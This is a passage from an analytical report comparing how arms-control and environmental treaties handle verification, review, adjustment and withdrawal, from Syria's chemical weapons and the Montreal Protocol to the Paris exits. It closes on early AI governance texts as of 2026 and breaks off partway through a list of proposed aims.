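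Syria tested what inspectors can do when a member cheats. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states removed and destroyed within about a year. But Syria had not declared everything. Its air force went on dropping chlorine, and in April 2017 it used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun.

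A joint UN-OPCW team found the Syrian government responsible for chemical attacks. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. The treaty's members could still act, because they can decide by a two-thirds vote. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. None of this stopped the attacks, which became rarer mainly as the government won back territory. After rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, several times the number Syria had declared.

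In September 2017, Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons under international inspection. Less than six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Laboratories working for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, and Britain accused Russia, which denied responsibility. Inspectors verifying declared stocks could not have counted an undeclared weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the executive council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote, but no government has ever requested one.

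The members responded in 2019 by using the treaty's adjustment procedure to add the Novichok agents to its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. The change took effect the following June.

Like those of the NPT, the convention's review conferences in 2018 and 2023 ended without an agreed document. Inspectors kept working, and members could still take decisions by vote. A failed review matters less when a treaty's inspectors and members can act between reviews.

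### Biological weapons: a ban that nobody could check

Governments agreed to ban biological weapons two decades before chemical ones, partly because they considered biological weapons less useful. The United States had given up its own in 1969, judging them of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

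The Soviet Union expanded its programme soon after signing. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in 1974, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this but had no right to visit. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, 17 years after the convention entered into force.

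In this case review conferences did lead to new measures and negotiations. The 1986 conference introduced annual declarations about laboratories and outbreaks of disease, although in most years fewer than half of the members submitted them. The 1991 conference asked experts to study verification, and their work led to formal negotiations, which began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had a draft protocol of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, allowed visits to some of them, provided for investigations of suspected breaches, and created an organisation to administer these measures.

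The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiators argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. American drug firms shared the worry about exposure, and no manufacturers' association campaigned for the protocol as the chemical industry had for the Chemical Weapons Convention. That autumn, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. In December the United States still proposed ending the negotiations, and the review conference had to adjourn for a year.

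A new crisis may not lead to stronger treaty clauses. The 2001 anthrax letters made Americans more afraid of biological weapons, but the government responded by funding defensive research, which gave it more work that it wanted to keep from inspectors.

### Where the biological talks stood in 2026

Formal work on verification resumed only after the 2022 review conference, which created a working group to strengthen the convention. Italy's Leonardo Bencini, who presided over that conference, called this the end of a 21-year deadlock. The conference had hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, according to CBW Events (2025), a monitoring service that reports on the meetings, but the group did not finish by then.

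By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had settled the great majority of the draft report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that they had agreed on almost all the wording on verification. That wording only lists topics that future talks might cover, and delegates were not close to agreeing on inspectors. They had also discussed two permanent bodies, one to advise on science and the other to promote cooperation and assistance. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over trade, in which some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment while others want to remain free to refuse sales that could help a weapons programme.

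Five working days of negotiation remained, in December 2026. *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the session opened with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who warned that artificial intelligence was increasing the threat from biological weapons. Bencini had warned in August that without agreement the whole process risked "imploding". Some delegates were already wondering whether to move the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

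Meanwhile, the convention's ordinary business has suffered. The annual meeting in December 2025 could not adopt a programme of work or its rules of procedure because each required consensus (UNODA 2025). CBW Events had noted before the meeting that members had not properly discussed the budget or the support unit's annual report since 2022. With four staff and no power to decide anything without consensus, the convention has little protection against remaining in force but ceasing to function.

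### Mines: a campaign in place of an inspectorate

The Mine Ban Treaty began with campaigners. Talks on mines under an older UN convention required consensus and had produced only modest restrictions. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. 122 governments signed in December 1997, two months after the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator won the Nobel Peace Prize. Global Rift recounts that supporters deliberately bypassed the consensus rule. They got a clear ban quickly, but without the United States, Russia or China.

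Members report every year on their stocks, minefields and destruction work. The treaty also has a procedure for suspected breaches, set out in UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer of Anti-Personnel Mines*. A party can demand an explanation, which is due within 28 days. If the answer does not satisfy the other members, a majority can send up to nine experts on 72 hours' notice, for no more than two weeks. They have never sent such a mission.

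Campaigners do much of the checking instead. Their annual survey, Landmine Monitor (2025), names states that use or produce mines, including those outside the treaty. Public exposure can influence treaty members. Yemen's government admitted in 2013 that it had violated the treaty, after campaigners and journalists documented new minefields that Yemeni troops had laid in 2011. These methods suit mines because mines leave victims and metal in the ground, unlike work in a laboratory.

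The treaty also influenced some countries outside it. The United States stopped producing anti-personnel mines and, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, did not use them, according to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

### Six months' notice beside a war

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the ban, and in April Finland announced that it intended to leave too. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed their withdrawal notices on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August.

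Leaving the treaty is legally easier than leaving the nuclear, chemical or biological treaties. A departing state must explain its reasons in full, but need not claim that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The wartime rule applies if the state is at war on the day its notice expires, even if it gave notice in peacetime. If Russia had attacked Estonia in November 2025 and the fighting had continued past 27 December, when Estonia's notice expired, Estonia would have had to obey the ban until the war ended.

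The drafters included this rule because they meant the treaty to protect civilians during wars, and a ban that an army could drop when fighting began would protect very few. The Geneva Conventions on the treatment of prisoners and civilians contain a similar rule. The clause works best for a government that has already decided to live without mines but might give way under wartime pressure, and it works badly for one that fears invasion and has not yet decided.

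Opponents used the six months to campaign. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) lists at least 22 member states, the Red Cross and more than 100 Nobel laureates among those who expressed concern, and 80,000 Europeans signed a petition. None of the five governments revoked its notice. The final report of the members' meeting that December included an expression of regret that New Zealand and four Latin American states considered too weak.

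The notice period also did not protect anyone by giving rivals time to respond, because the rival was Russia, which was already using mines on a large scale. The five states needed time themselves. Newdick (2026) reports in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* that Finland was still planning in October 2026 to produce a million mines domestically.

Members that stay in the treaty can still create difficulties for a state that leaves. The treaty forbids members to assist anyone with banned mines, and FOI expects Sweden's strict reading of this duty to complicate its close defence cooperation with Finland. That prospect did not keep Finland in the treaty.

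The norm has also weakened outside the treaty. On 2 December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted geographical limits on US forces' use of mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes part of the toll to new use and production.

### How far inspectors explain the difference

The best-known violations of these treaties came to light in various ways:

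| Violation | What first exposed it | What inspectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological programme | An anthrax leak, then defectors | The treaty had none |
| Iraq's nuclear programme, 1980s | Defeat in war | Missed it at first, then dismantled it |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | IAEA samples | Found it |
| Iran's secret enrichment plant, 2002 | Exiles, in public | Investigated it |
| Syria's chemical attacks | Victims and witnesses | Confirmed them, and later named the perpetrator |
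| Novichok in Salisbury | The poisoning itself | Confirmed the agent |
| Yemen's new minefields, 2011 | Campaigners and journalists | The treaty had none |

Inspectors made the first public discovery in only one of the seven cases. More often they confirmed an earlier accusation, and other governments then had to answer the finding. Inspections may have helped more by deterring governments from starting programmes they expected inspectors to find, but the list cannot show how often this happened.

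The chemical and biological weapons conventions offer the closest comparison. Both ban a whole class of weapon, permit the related civilian industry and have almost the same members. Governments destroyed 72,000 tonnes of weapons under the chemical convention while inspectors watched. The biological convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built an arsenal while a party to it. Inspection may not explain the whole difference.

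Much of it comes from the weapons themselves, however. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, which fill bunkers and are slow and dangerous to destroy. A biological programme can keep a few vials of a pathogen and grow what it needs within weeks, in fermenters that also make vaccines. It can sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. Even a laboratory that does only defensive research may be unable to prove it, because that research uses many of the same organisms and methods as weapons work. Coe and Vaynman's dilemma is severe here, and the American objections of 2001 were a version of it.

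Negotiators finished the biological convention in 1972, when Moscow refused almost any foreign inspection on its soil. The chemical convention was finished just after the Cold War, when the two countries with large chemical stocks wanted to get rid of them because they were ageing. It has inspectors partly because its most important members were already willing to disarm, so simply comparing the two treaties overstates what the inspectors achieved.

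Inspections can still sometimes uncover biological weapons work. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq compared suppliers' records with hospital needs and found that the country had imported many tonnes of bacterial growth medium that it could not explain. In July 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted having produced biological weapons. Those inspectors had powers that no state has accepted voluntarily, backed by sanctions on a defeated country. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's facilities in the early 1990s, but they quarrelled over access to Russian military sites, and the visits soon stopped.

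A modest inspectorate might also help members that comply. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine and used the convention's complaint procedure for the first time. Its proposal for an investigation failed in the Security Council, where only China voted with it, but Russia kept repeating the charge. The convention had no standing body that could visit the laboratories and publish a finding that other governments trusted.

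## Case histories: ozone, ship pollution and climate

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has no inspectors either. Its members report their own production and trade, much as members of the mine ban report their own minefields. Yet none of its 198 parties has left, and they have stopped making almost all the chemicals they first set out to control. A state that makes a banned refrigerant earns some money but gains no military lead, so the temptation to cheat is smaller than with weapons. But the treaty also has several mechanisms that arms treaties usually lack, and governments kept using them long after the public had stopped worrying.

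### Limits that tighten without ratification

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987.

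Its first limits were modest, but the parties soon tightened them:

| Decision | Limit on industrialised countries' use of the main CFCs | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, 1987 | Half of 1986 levels from mid-1998 | January 1989 |
| London adjustment, 1990 | Zero from 2000 | March 1991 |
| Copenhagen adjustment, 1992 | A quarter of 1986 levels from 1994, zero from 1996 | September 1993 |

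Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out how the parties can adjust its limits. At least every four years they must reassess the limits, using reports from panels of experts on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Any proposal to tighten a limit must reach the parties six months before they meet. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision then binds every party, including any that voted against it, normally six months after the UN circulates it. A government that cannot accept the new limit can escape it only by leaving the treaty, on one year's notice.

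The parties have never had to vote on an adjustment. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, point out that negotiators often reach consensus because everyone can guess how a vote would go. The original voting rule required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the big industrial users. The 1990 London Amendment (text held by UNEP, the UN's environment programme) replaced this requirement with the two separate majorities, so developing countries could block a change as a group.

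The parties adopted both adjustments and a formal amendment at their 1997 meeting, which shows how much time the adjustment procedure saves. The parties need an amendment to add a new chemical or a new kind of duty, and it binds only the states that ratify it. The adjustments entered into force on 5 June 1998, less than nine months after the meeting, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997). The amendment took more than two years to enter into force for the first group of states, and the United States did not ratify it until 2003.

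Few treaties give a majority this much power. Bélanger and Morin examined 691 environmental treaties and found 491 amendment procedures in 335 of them. By their counts, only about 30 of these procedures let a majority change the rules without allowing dissenters to remain members under the old ones. The Stockholm Convention on long-lived toxic chemicals is more typical. Its members have added 20 substances to the original 12, but Australia has accepted none of the additions, India eight and China 11.

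Treaties with an explicit amendment procedure have had 1.42 amendments on average, compared with 0.10 for those without one. This gap is hard to interpret because negotiators are more likely to include a procedure when they expect to need it. Treaties with a procedure also have more members, with a median of 13 compared with 6.

Starting with modest limits and tightening them later also avoided a danger described in the two-rival model, that frightened governments may accept limits they cannot sustain. In 1987 nobody knew how to replace CFCs in every use. By 1990 and 1992 the technology panel, which included engineers from companies that made and used the chemicals, could tell governments which industries could switch and how soon. Governments also had to return to the subject on the panels' timetable, whether or not voters were thinking about it.

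### Trade bans, money and extra time

The protocol uses issue linkage within a single market by tying trade in CFCs to treaty membership. From 1990 each party had to ban imports of the main CFCs from states outside the treaty, and from 1993 exports to them. The parties also listed products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, for a further import ban.

Under Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, a state outside the treaty can still trade if the parties find that it fully obeys the limits, so the trade restrictions depend more on a state's conduct than on its membership. A party that rejects the limits on a particular chemical is treated as a non-party for that chemical. Staying out of an amendment can therefore expose a party to trade restrictions, a penalty that the Stockholm Convention lacks.

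Barrett and Dannenberg's work on trade suggests that linkage can fail if too few states take part. The protocol reduced this risk because it could not enter into force until at least 11 ratifying states accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. Outsiders therefore faced a large closed market from the start, and each new member shrank the market still open to them. Taiwan, which cannot join UN treaties, followed the limits partly to protect its exports. How many other governments joined because of the trade bans is unclear, since nearly all joined and the parties seldom had to exclude anyone.

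Trade pressure alone did not persuade China and India to join, as both had large populations, few refrigerators and plans to make many more. They stayed out until countries agreed at the 1990 London meeting to create the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries pay into the fund, which covers developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", such as the extra expense of converting a refrigerator factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person could also delay the first limits by ten years.

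The delay for poorer states had an end date, but the money still mattered after they joined. Article 5 states that their ability to comply will depend on the promised finance and technology. If these fall short, a developing country can notify the secretariat, and the other parties cannot use the non-compliance procedure against it until they have met to consider the matter. Donors agree on new contributions every three years. The ozone treaty's poorer members therefore kept the kind of leverage that states without nuclear weapons gave up in 1995.

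The parties also used money when a large industrial country, Russia, could not meet the 1996 deadline after the Soviet economy collapsed. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors paid to close its CFC plants, which stopped production in 2000. This approach fits the Chayeses' view that many breaches come from limited capacity. It would be less useful against a government that could comply but preferred not to.

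### How the producers came to gain

In 1980 American producers and users of CFCs formed an alliance to oppose further regulation. The largest producer, DuPont, had been researching substitutes but cut back when new limits began to seem unlikely. Substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay the difference while CFCs remained legal.

The alliance changed its position in September 1986, a year before the Montreal meeting, and accepted international limits. American companies expected their own government to act anyway, because environmental groups had sued to make it act. A treaty would at least put European and Japanese competitors under the same limits. In March 1988, after a scientific panel found ozone losses over the populated northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

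Producers could also expect to earn more from the replacements. CFCs were an old product that many firms could make, so margins were thin. Only a few companies had the chemists, patents and capital to develop hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. Each cut in the CFC limit moved customers from a crowded market to one that these companies dominated. The limits also made CFCs scarce, which raised their price. The United States introduced a tax in 1990 partly to capture the resulting windfall profits.

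Once a company had built an HFC plant, it had a reason to want the CFC ban kept and enforced, because illegal CFCs would undercut its product. The treaty therefore had domestic supporters whose interest in it did not depend on public fear. Unlike the recipients of the spending promised for New START, these producers stood to lose if the treaty failed.

As fear faded, the gain from leaving the treaty (t in the two-rival model) also fell. A country that left in 2000 would have had to reopen obsolete factories to make a product that most of the world no longer bought.

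### Design or cheap substitutes?

A sceptic can reply that ozone was an easy problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion over the following decades and bring benefits worth more than $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the same estimates, the benefits to the United States would have far exceeded the costs even if it alone had cut its CFCs. If a country gains from restraint whatever others do, a treaty needs little enforcement to sustain that restraint.

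A cheaper substitute was not enough to end the use of CFCs in aerosol cans worldwide, even though this was the easiest use to end. Hydrocarbon propellants were already cheaper than CFCs in the 1970s, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but European manufacturers kept filling cans with CFCs until the late 1980s. Meanwhile, CFC use in refrigeration, foam and cleaning grew.

Methyl bromide, a pesticide that American strawberry growers used to fumigate soil, was a harder case because its replacements worked less well and growers had no stake in selling them. The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to end most uses by 2005, but that year the United States had exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 consumption. The growers won a long delay, but the exemptions needed the other parties' approval, and the exempted amount fell from about 9,500 tonnes in 2005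 to under 250 by 2016.

These cases suggest that the treaty limits created a market for substitutes, which in turn made tighter limits affordable. The same clauses still worked where replacement was difficult, but they took much longer. Neither case shows that the clauses would work for a technology whose users see no acceptable replacement.

### CFC-11, a breach found by measuring the air

The parties had agreed to end CFC production for ordinary uses by 2010. CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, was still leaking from old buildings and refrigerators, but its concentration in the air should have been falling faster as those stocks ran down. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012.

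Slower removal of the gas in the upper atmosphere might have explained this, so Montzka and colleagues looked for signs of new emissions. Most industry is in the northern hemisphere, so new emissions would probably widen the gap between northern and southern concentrations of CFC-11. That gap had grown by 50 per cent. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 also carried more of other industrial chemicals, which it had not done before 2013. The researchers used wind patterns to trace this air to eastern Asia.

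Montzka and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. The increase of 13,000 tonnes was uncertain by 5,000 either way, and changes in air circulation meant the true rise might be as little as half the estimate. Old foam was an unlikely source, because the share of it leaking each year would have had to double over 15 years. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again without reporting it.

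The finding, published in May 2018, did not identify who was responsible. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam manufacturers in several Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. Limits on that alternative had begun to tighten for developing countries in 2013, so phasing it out may have increased the temptation to evade the ban on CFC-11. In 2019 scientists used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace between 40 and 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

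China inspected foam factories, prosecuted some offenders and expanded its own monitoring. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly 52,000 tonnes, about the level before the rise. Nobody has publicly accounted for all of the illegal production, so it is uncertain how much of the fall came from Chinese enforcement and how much from producers who stopped once they knew scientists were watching.

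The extra emissions did limited damage because they lasted only a few years. EFCTC, a group representing European producers of fluorinated gases, put the addition at about 1 per cent of the chlorine in the upper atmosphere and said that ozone recovery would not suffer significantly even if the emissions continued. EFCTC has an interest in the treaty's reputation, but it also wanted investigators to find the source. Montzka and colleagues found that the extra emissions had slowed the decline in total chlorine by about 22 per cent.

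Monitoring had mixed success in this episode, decades after the public alarm. The treaty's own data showed production near zero throughout, and scientists took more than five years to establish that the data were wrong. They worked for national agencies and universities, whose budgets the parties do not control. But CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so illegal producers could not hide it from distant instruments for long. The episode also shows that a government can stay in a treaty, and even accept money to close its factories, while companies on its territory break the rules.

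### Kigali: a new job for an old treaty

HFCs do not harm ozone, but many of them warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The phase-out of CFCs had created a large market for HFCs. In October 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs as well, although these lay outside the protocol's original purpose.

The Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs, reuses most of the Montreal Protocol's mechanisms. Most industrialised countries had to cut their use to 90 per cent of their baseline in 2019 and 60 per cent in 2024, and must reach 15 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and have until 2045 to cut it by 80 per cent. A smaller group, mainly countries with very hot climates, starts in 2028. The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' extra costs, and the parties can tighten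 the schedules by adjustment. But because the treaty had not covered HFCs before, each state first had to ratify the amendment, and more than 160 parties have done so.

American industry again supported the change, since companies such as Honeywell and Chemours held patents on the next generation of refrigerants. Donald Trump signed a law to phase down HFCs in December 2020, after his administration had left the Paris climate agreement. In September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 to 27. Business support made HFC limits possible in a country deeply divided over climate policy.

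In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, having a narrow task makes an organisation vulnerable. The ozone institutions had nearly completed such a task, but they extended it to a related problem that involved the same companies, officials and kinds of equipment. A weapons treaty could do the same only if its inspectors' skills were useful against another danger that governments also wanted to limit.

### Tankers: two rules in one treaty system

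Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater to stay stable on the return voyage. Before loading again, crews pumped the water into the sea, along with the oil left in the tanks. From the 1950s, governments tried to stop this by limiting how much oil a ship could discharge, and where. In the 1970s, after several tanker accidents off the American coast, they also required owners to install equipment that kept oil and water apart or reduced the residue.

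In *Regime Design Matters*, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared how well the two rules worked. Tanker operators often ignored the discharge limits, while owners overwhelmingly obeyed the equipment rule. By 1991 more than nine in ten large tankers had the equipment the treaty required for their age.

The comparison is unusually reliable because it largely avoids selection bias. The same countries belonged to both systems over the same years, and the same industry had to obey both and had strong financial reasons to violate each. Differences between member states in wealth, political system or concern for the sea therefore cannot explain the result. The equipment rule was also more expensive to obey than the discharge limits. Separate tanks for seawater left less room for cargo, and most shipping states opposed them because obeying the discharge limits would have protected the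 sea for less money. If cost had determined compliance, owners would have violated the equipment rule more often.

Limits on discharging oil at sea were hard to enforce. A captain could pump out oil far from land at night, and investigators could seldom match a slick to a ship. When they could, the case usually went to the country where the ship was registered, which had little interest in prosecuting. As a hypothetical example, if a discharge saves $10,000 and carries a 1 per cent chance of a $20,000 fine, the expected penalty is only $200. The fine would have to be fifty times larger to remove the gain.

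An owner who wanted a tanker without the required tanks faced obstacles before the ship sailed, because shipyards, insurers and the private companies that certify ships would all notice. Port inspectors could see the equipment at any time, and a port state could detain a ship that lacked it, which costs an owner far more than a typical fine. Mitchell concludes that the equipment rule succeeded because it made breaches visible, used credible penalties and existing inspection networks, and prevented violations instead of trying to deter them.

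Some differences between the rules remain. Owners choose equipment while crews carry out discharges, and researchers can count tanks more reliably than they can measure oil released at sea. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) also traces the stronger rules to a change of leadership from Britain to the United States, which cared more about the problem, had more power over other states and could learn from over 15 years of failed policy. American pressure helps explain why the equipment rule existed, but it does not easily explain why the same ships went on breaking the discharge limits.

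The equipment rule also made restraint last after the accidents had faded from the news. A tanker stays in service for twenty years or more, and an owner gains nothing by removing separate ballast tanks from a finished ship. The discharge limits, by contrast, depended on the crew choosing to comply on every voyage.

### Kyoto and Canada's exit

Limits on greenhouse gas emissions are harder to build into equipment that everyone already has to buy. The 1992 UN climate convention set a general aim of preventing dangerous warming. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol added binding limits for industrialised countries for a first period from 2008 to 2012. It copied some of the ozone treaty's approach, including lighter duties for poorer states, but not its trade restrictions against countries that didn't join. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

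Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level. By 2010 they were well above that level, partly because production from Alberta's oil sands had grown. The government could still have complied by buying credits from other countries, which it said would cost about C$14 billion. Instead it gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. The withdrawal took effect a year later, on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first commitment period ended.

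Kyoto's penalty would have done little even if Canada had stayed. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period. But it could avoid this by leaving the treaty, or by staying and refusing a target for the next period, as Japan and Russia did. The notice clause kept Canada bound for nearly all of the first period, but it neither reduced Canadian emissions nor made Canada pay for them.

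Another delay occurred because the protocol lacked an adjustment procedure like the one for ozone, which takes less than a year. In December 2012 the parties adopted targets for 2013–2020 as an amendment, which needed acceptance by 144 states to enter into force. It did so on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it was meant to govern. Some governments applied the targets in the meantime, but for eight years the targets were not binding under international law.

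### Paris and the American departures

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country writes its own climate plan and replaces it every five years. The plan's contents are not binding, which made it easier for the United States, China and India to join. Article 28 bars a party from giving notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement enters into force for it, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after notice.

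Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Because of the waiting period, he could not give notice until November 2019, and the withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside. The four-year delay, as long as a presidential term, had made it easy for the next president to reverse Trump's decision.

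The waiting period did not delay the second US withdrawal, because it had expired by the time Trump returned to office in January 2025. Only the one-year notice period remained, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, with three years of his term left. According to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*, the United States is the only country to have left. A waiting period that starts only once, when a country joins, protects a treaty only from the first hostile government.

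The delay also did more to preserve membership than to constrain conduct. During the first notice period the Trump administration weakened domestic climate rules, and other parties had no way under the agreement to penalise it. During the second, Scientific American reported, the United States sent no delegation to the November 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil, although it was still a party.

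The administration then ordered withdrawal from 66 organisations and treaties, including the 1992 climate convention and the UN's scientific panel on climate change, in a presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 (WRI, *STATEMENT*, 2026). The United States gave formal notice that it was leaving the convention on 27 February 2026 (United Nations, *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)*, 2026). The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, so in early December 2026 the country is still a party and can revoke its notice. No state has left the convention before, according to E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026).

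This exit may be harder to reverse than the other two. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so Biden's quick return in 2021 depended on the United States still being a party to the convention, which it is now leaving. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a future president could use that vote to rejoin. A lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that opposes the withdrawal, thinks a new two-thirds majority would be nearly impossible to get, though the group says the next president could reverse the decision anyway.

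### What regular review kept going

The other members stayed when the United States left in 2020 and again in 2026. Members of the climate treaties meet at a conference every year, and they report their emissions and submit new plans on a fixed cycle. Governments therefore still had a forum after each American departure, and the United States had one to rejoin in 2021. In 2023 the first five-yearly stocktake of collective progress led to the first agreement at a UN climate conference to move away from fossil fuels in energy systems.

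Only about a dozen of the 195 parties met the cycle's deadline of 10 February 2025 for new plans with targets for 2035. By the end of the Brazilian conference that November, about 120 had submitted one. The annual meeting probably led some governments to submit sooner, since they dislike arriving without a plan, but those that arrived without one faced no penalty.

The Paris Agreement also hasn't secured enough restraint to meet its goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Global emissions reached a record in 2024, and the plans available in late 2025 would lead to about 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming by 2100 even if governments carried them out in full. Forecasts made before the agreement were a degree or more higher, but much of the improvement came from the falling cost of solar power, wind power and batteries. As in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, review may strengthen pledges more than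 it strengthens action.

The ozone treaty's reviews achieved more than the Paris stocktake because the parties could turn an expert report into a binding limit within a year. The stocktake ends in a request, and each government decides how to respond. Adopting the ozone procedure for the Paris Agreement would not remove the difference, because fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, while CFCs came from a small industry whose main companies could sell the replacement. Governments would probably not have joined if they had expected a majority to set their energy policy. A three-quarters vote can amend the Paris Agreement, but the amendment binds only the states that accept it.

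## What AI agreements and draft treaties say about duration, review and exit

No treaty in force in 2026 limits how capable an AI system a state or company may build. The texts that governments have agreed or proposed rely on reports and consultation, so they resemble the Paris Agreement more than the ozone treaty. Researchers have drafted stricter limits and thought more about how those limits should end.

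### A signed convention and a UN panel

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024. The EU and 11 states outside the Council, including the United States and Japan but not China, helped negotiate it. Parties must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security.

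The Council of Europe's AI convention has no end date. Under Article 35, a party can leave at any time without giving a reason, and its exit takes effect on the first day of the month following three months' notice. A conference of the parties meets when necessary, not at fixed intervals. Each party reports to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Council of Europe's existing staff support the conference, so the secretariat does not depend on the convention for its work. An amendment enters into force only when every party has accepted it.

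The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Albania signed a month later, bringing the Council of Europe's count of signatories to 21. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists both events but gives no date of entry into force for the EU, so the convention was evidently not yet in force that summer, two years after its adoption.

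The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a panel of 40 scientists who serve three-year terms and write an annual report on AI's risks and opportunities. The other is a yearly dialogue among governments, with its first meetings set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can impose duties on states, so states have no obligations to withdraw from. The two bodies resemble the ozone treaty's expert panels and meetings, but they lack the power to turn a report into a limit.

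### What governments announced in 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
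- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

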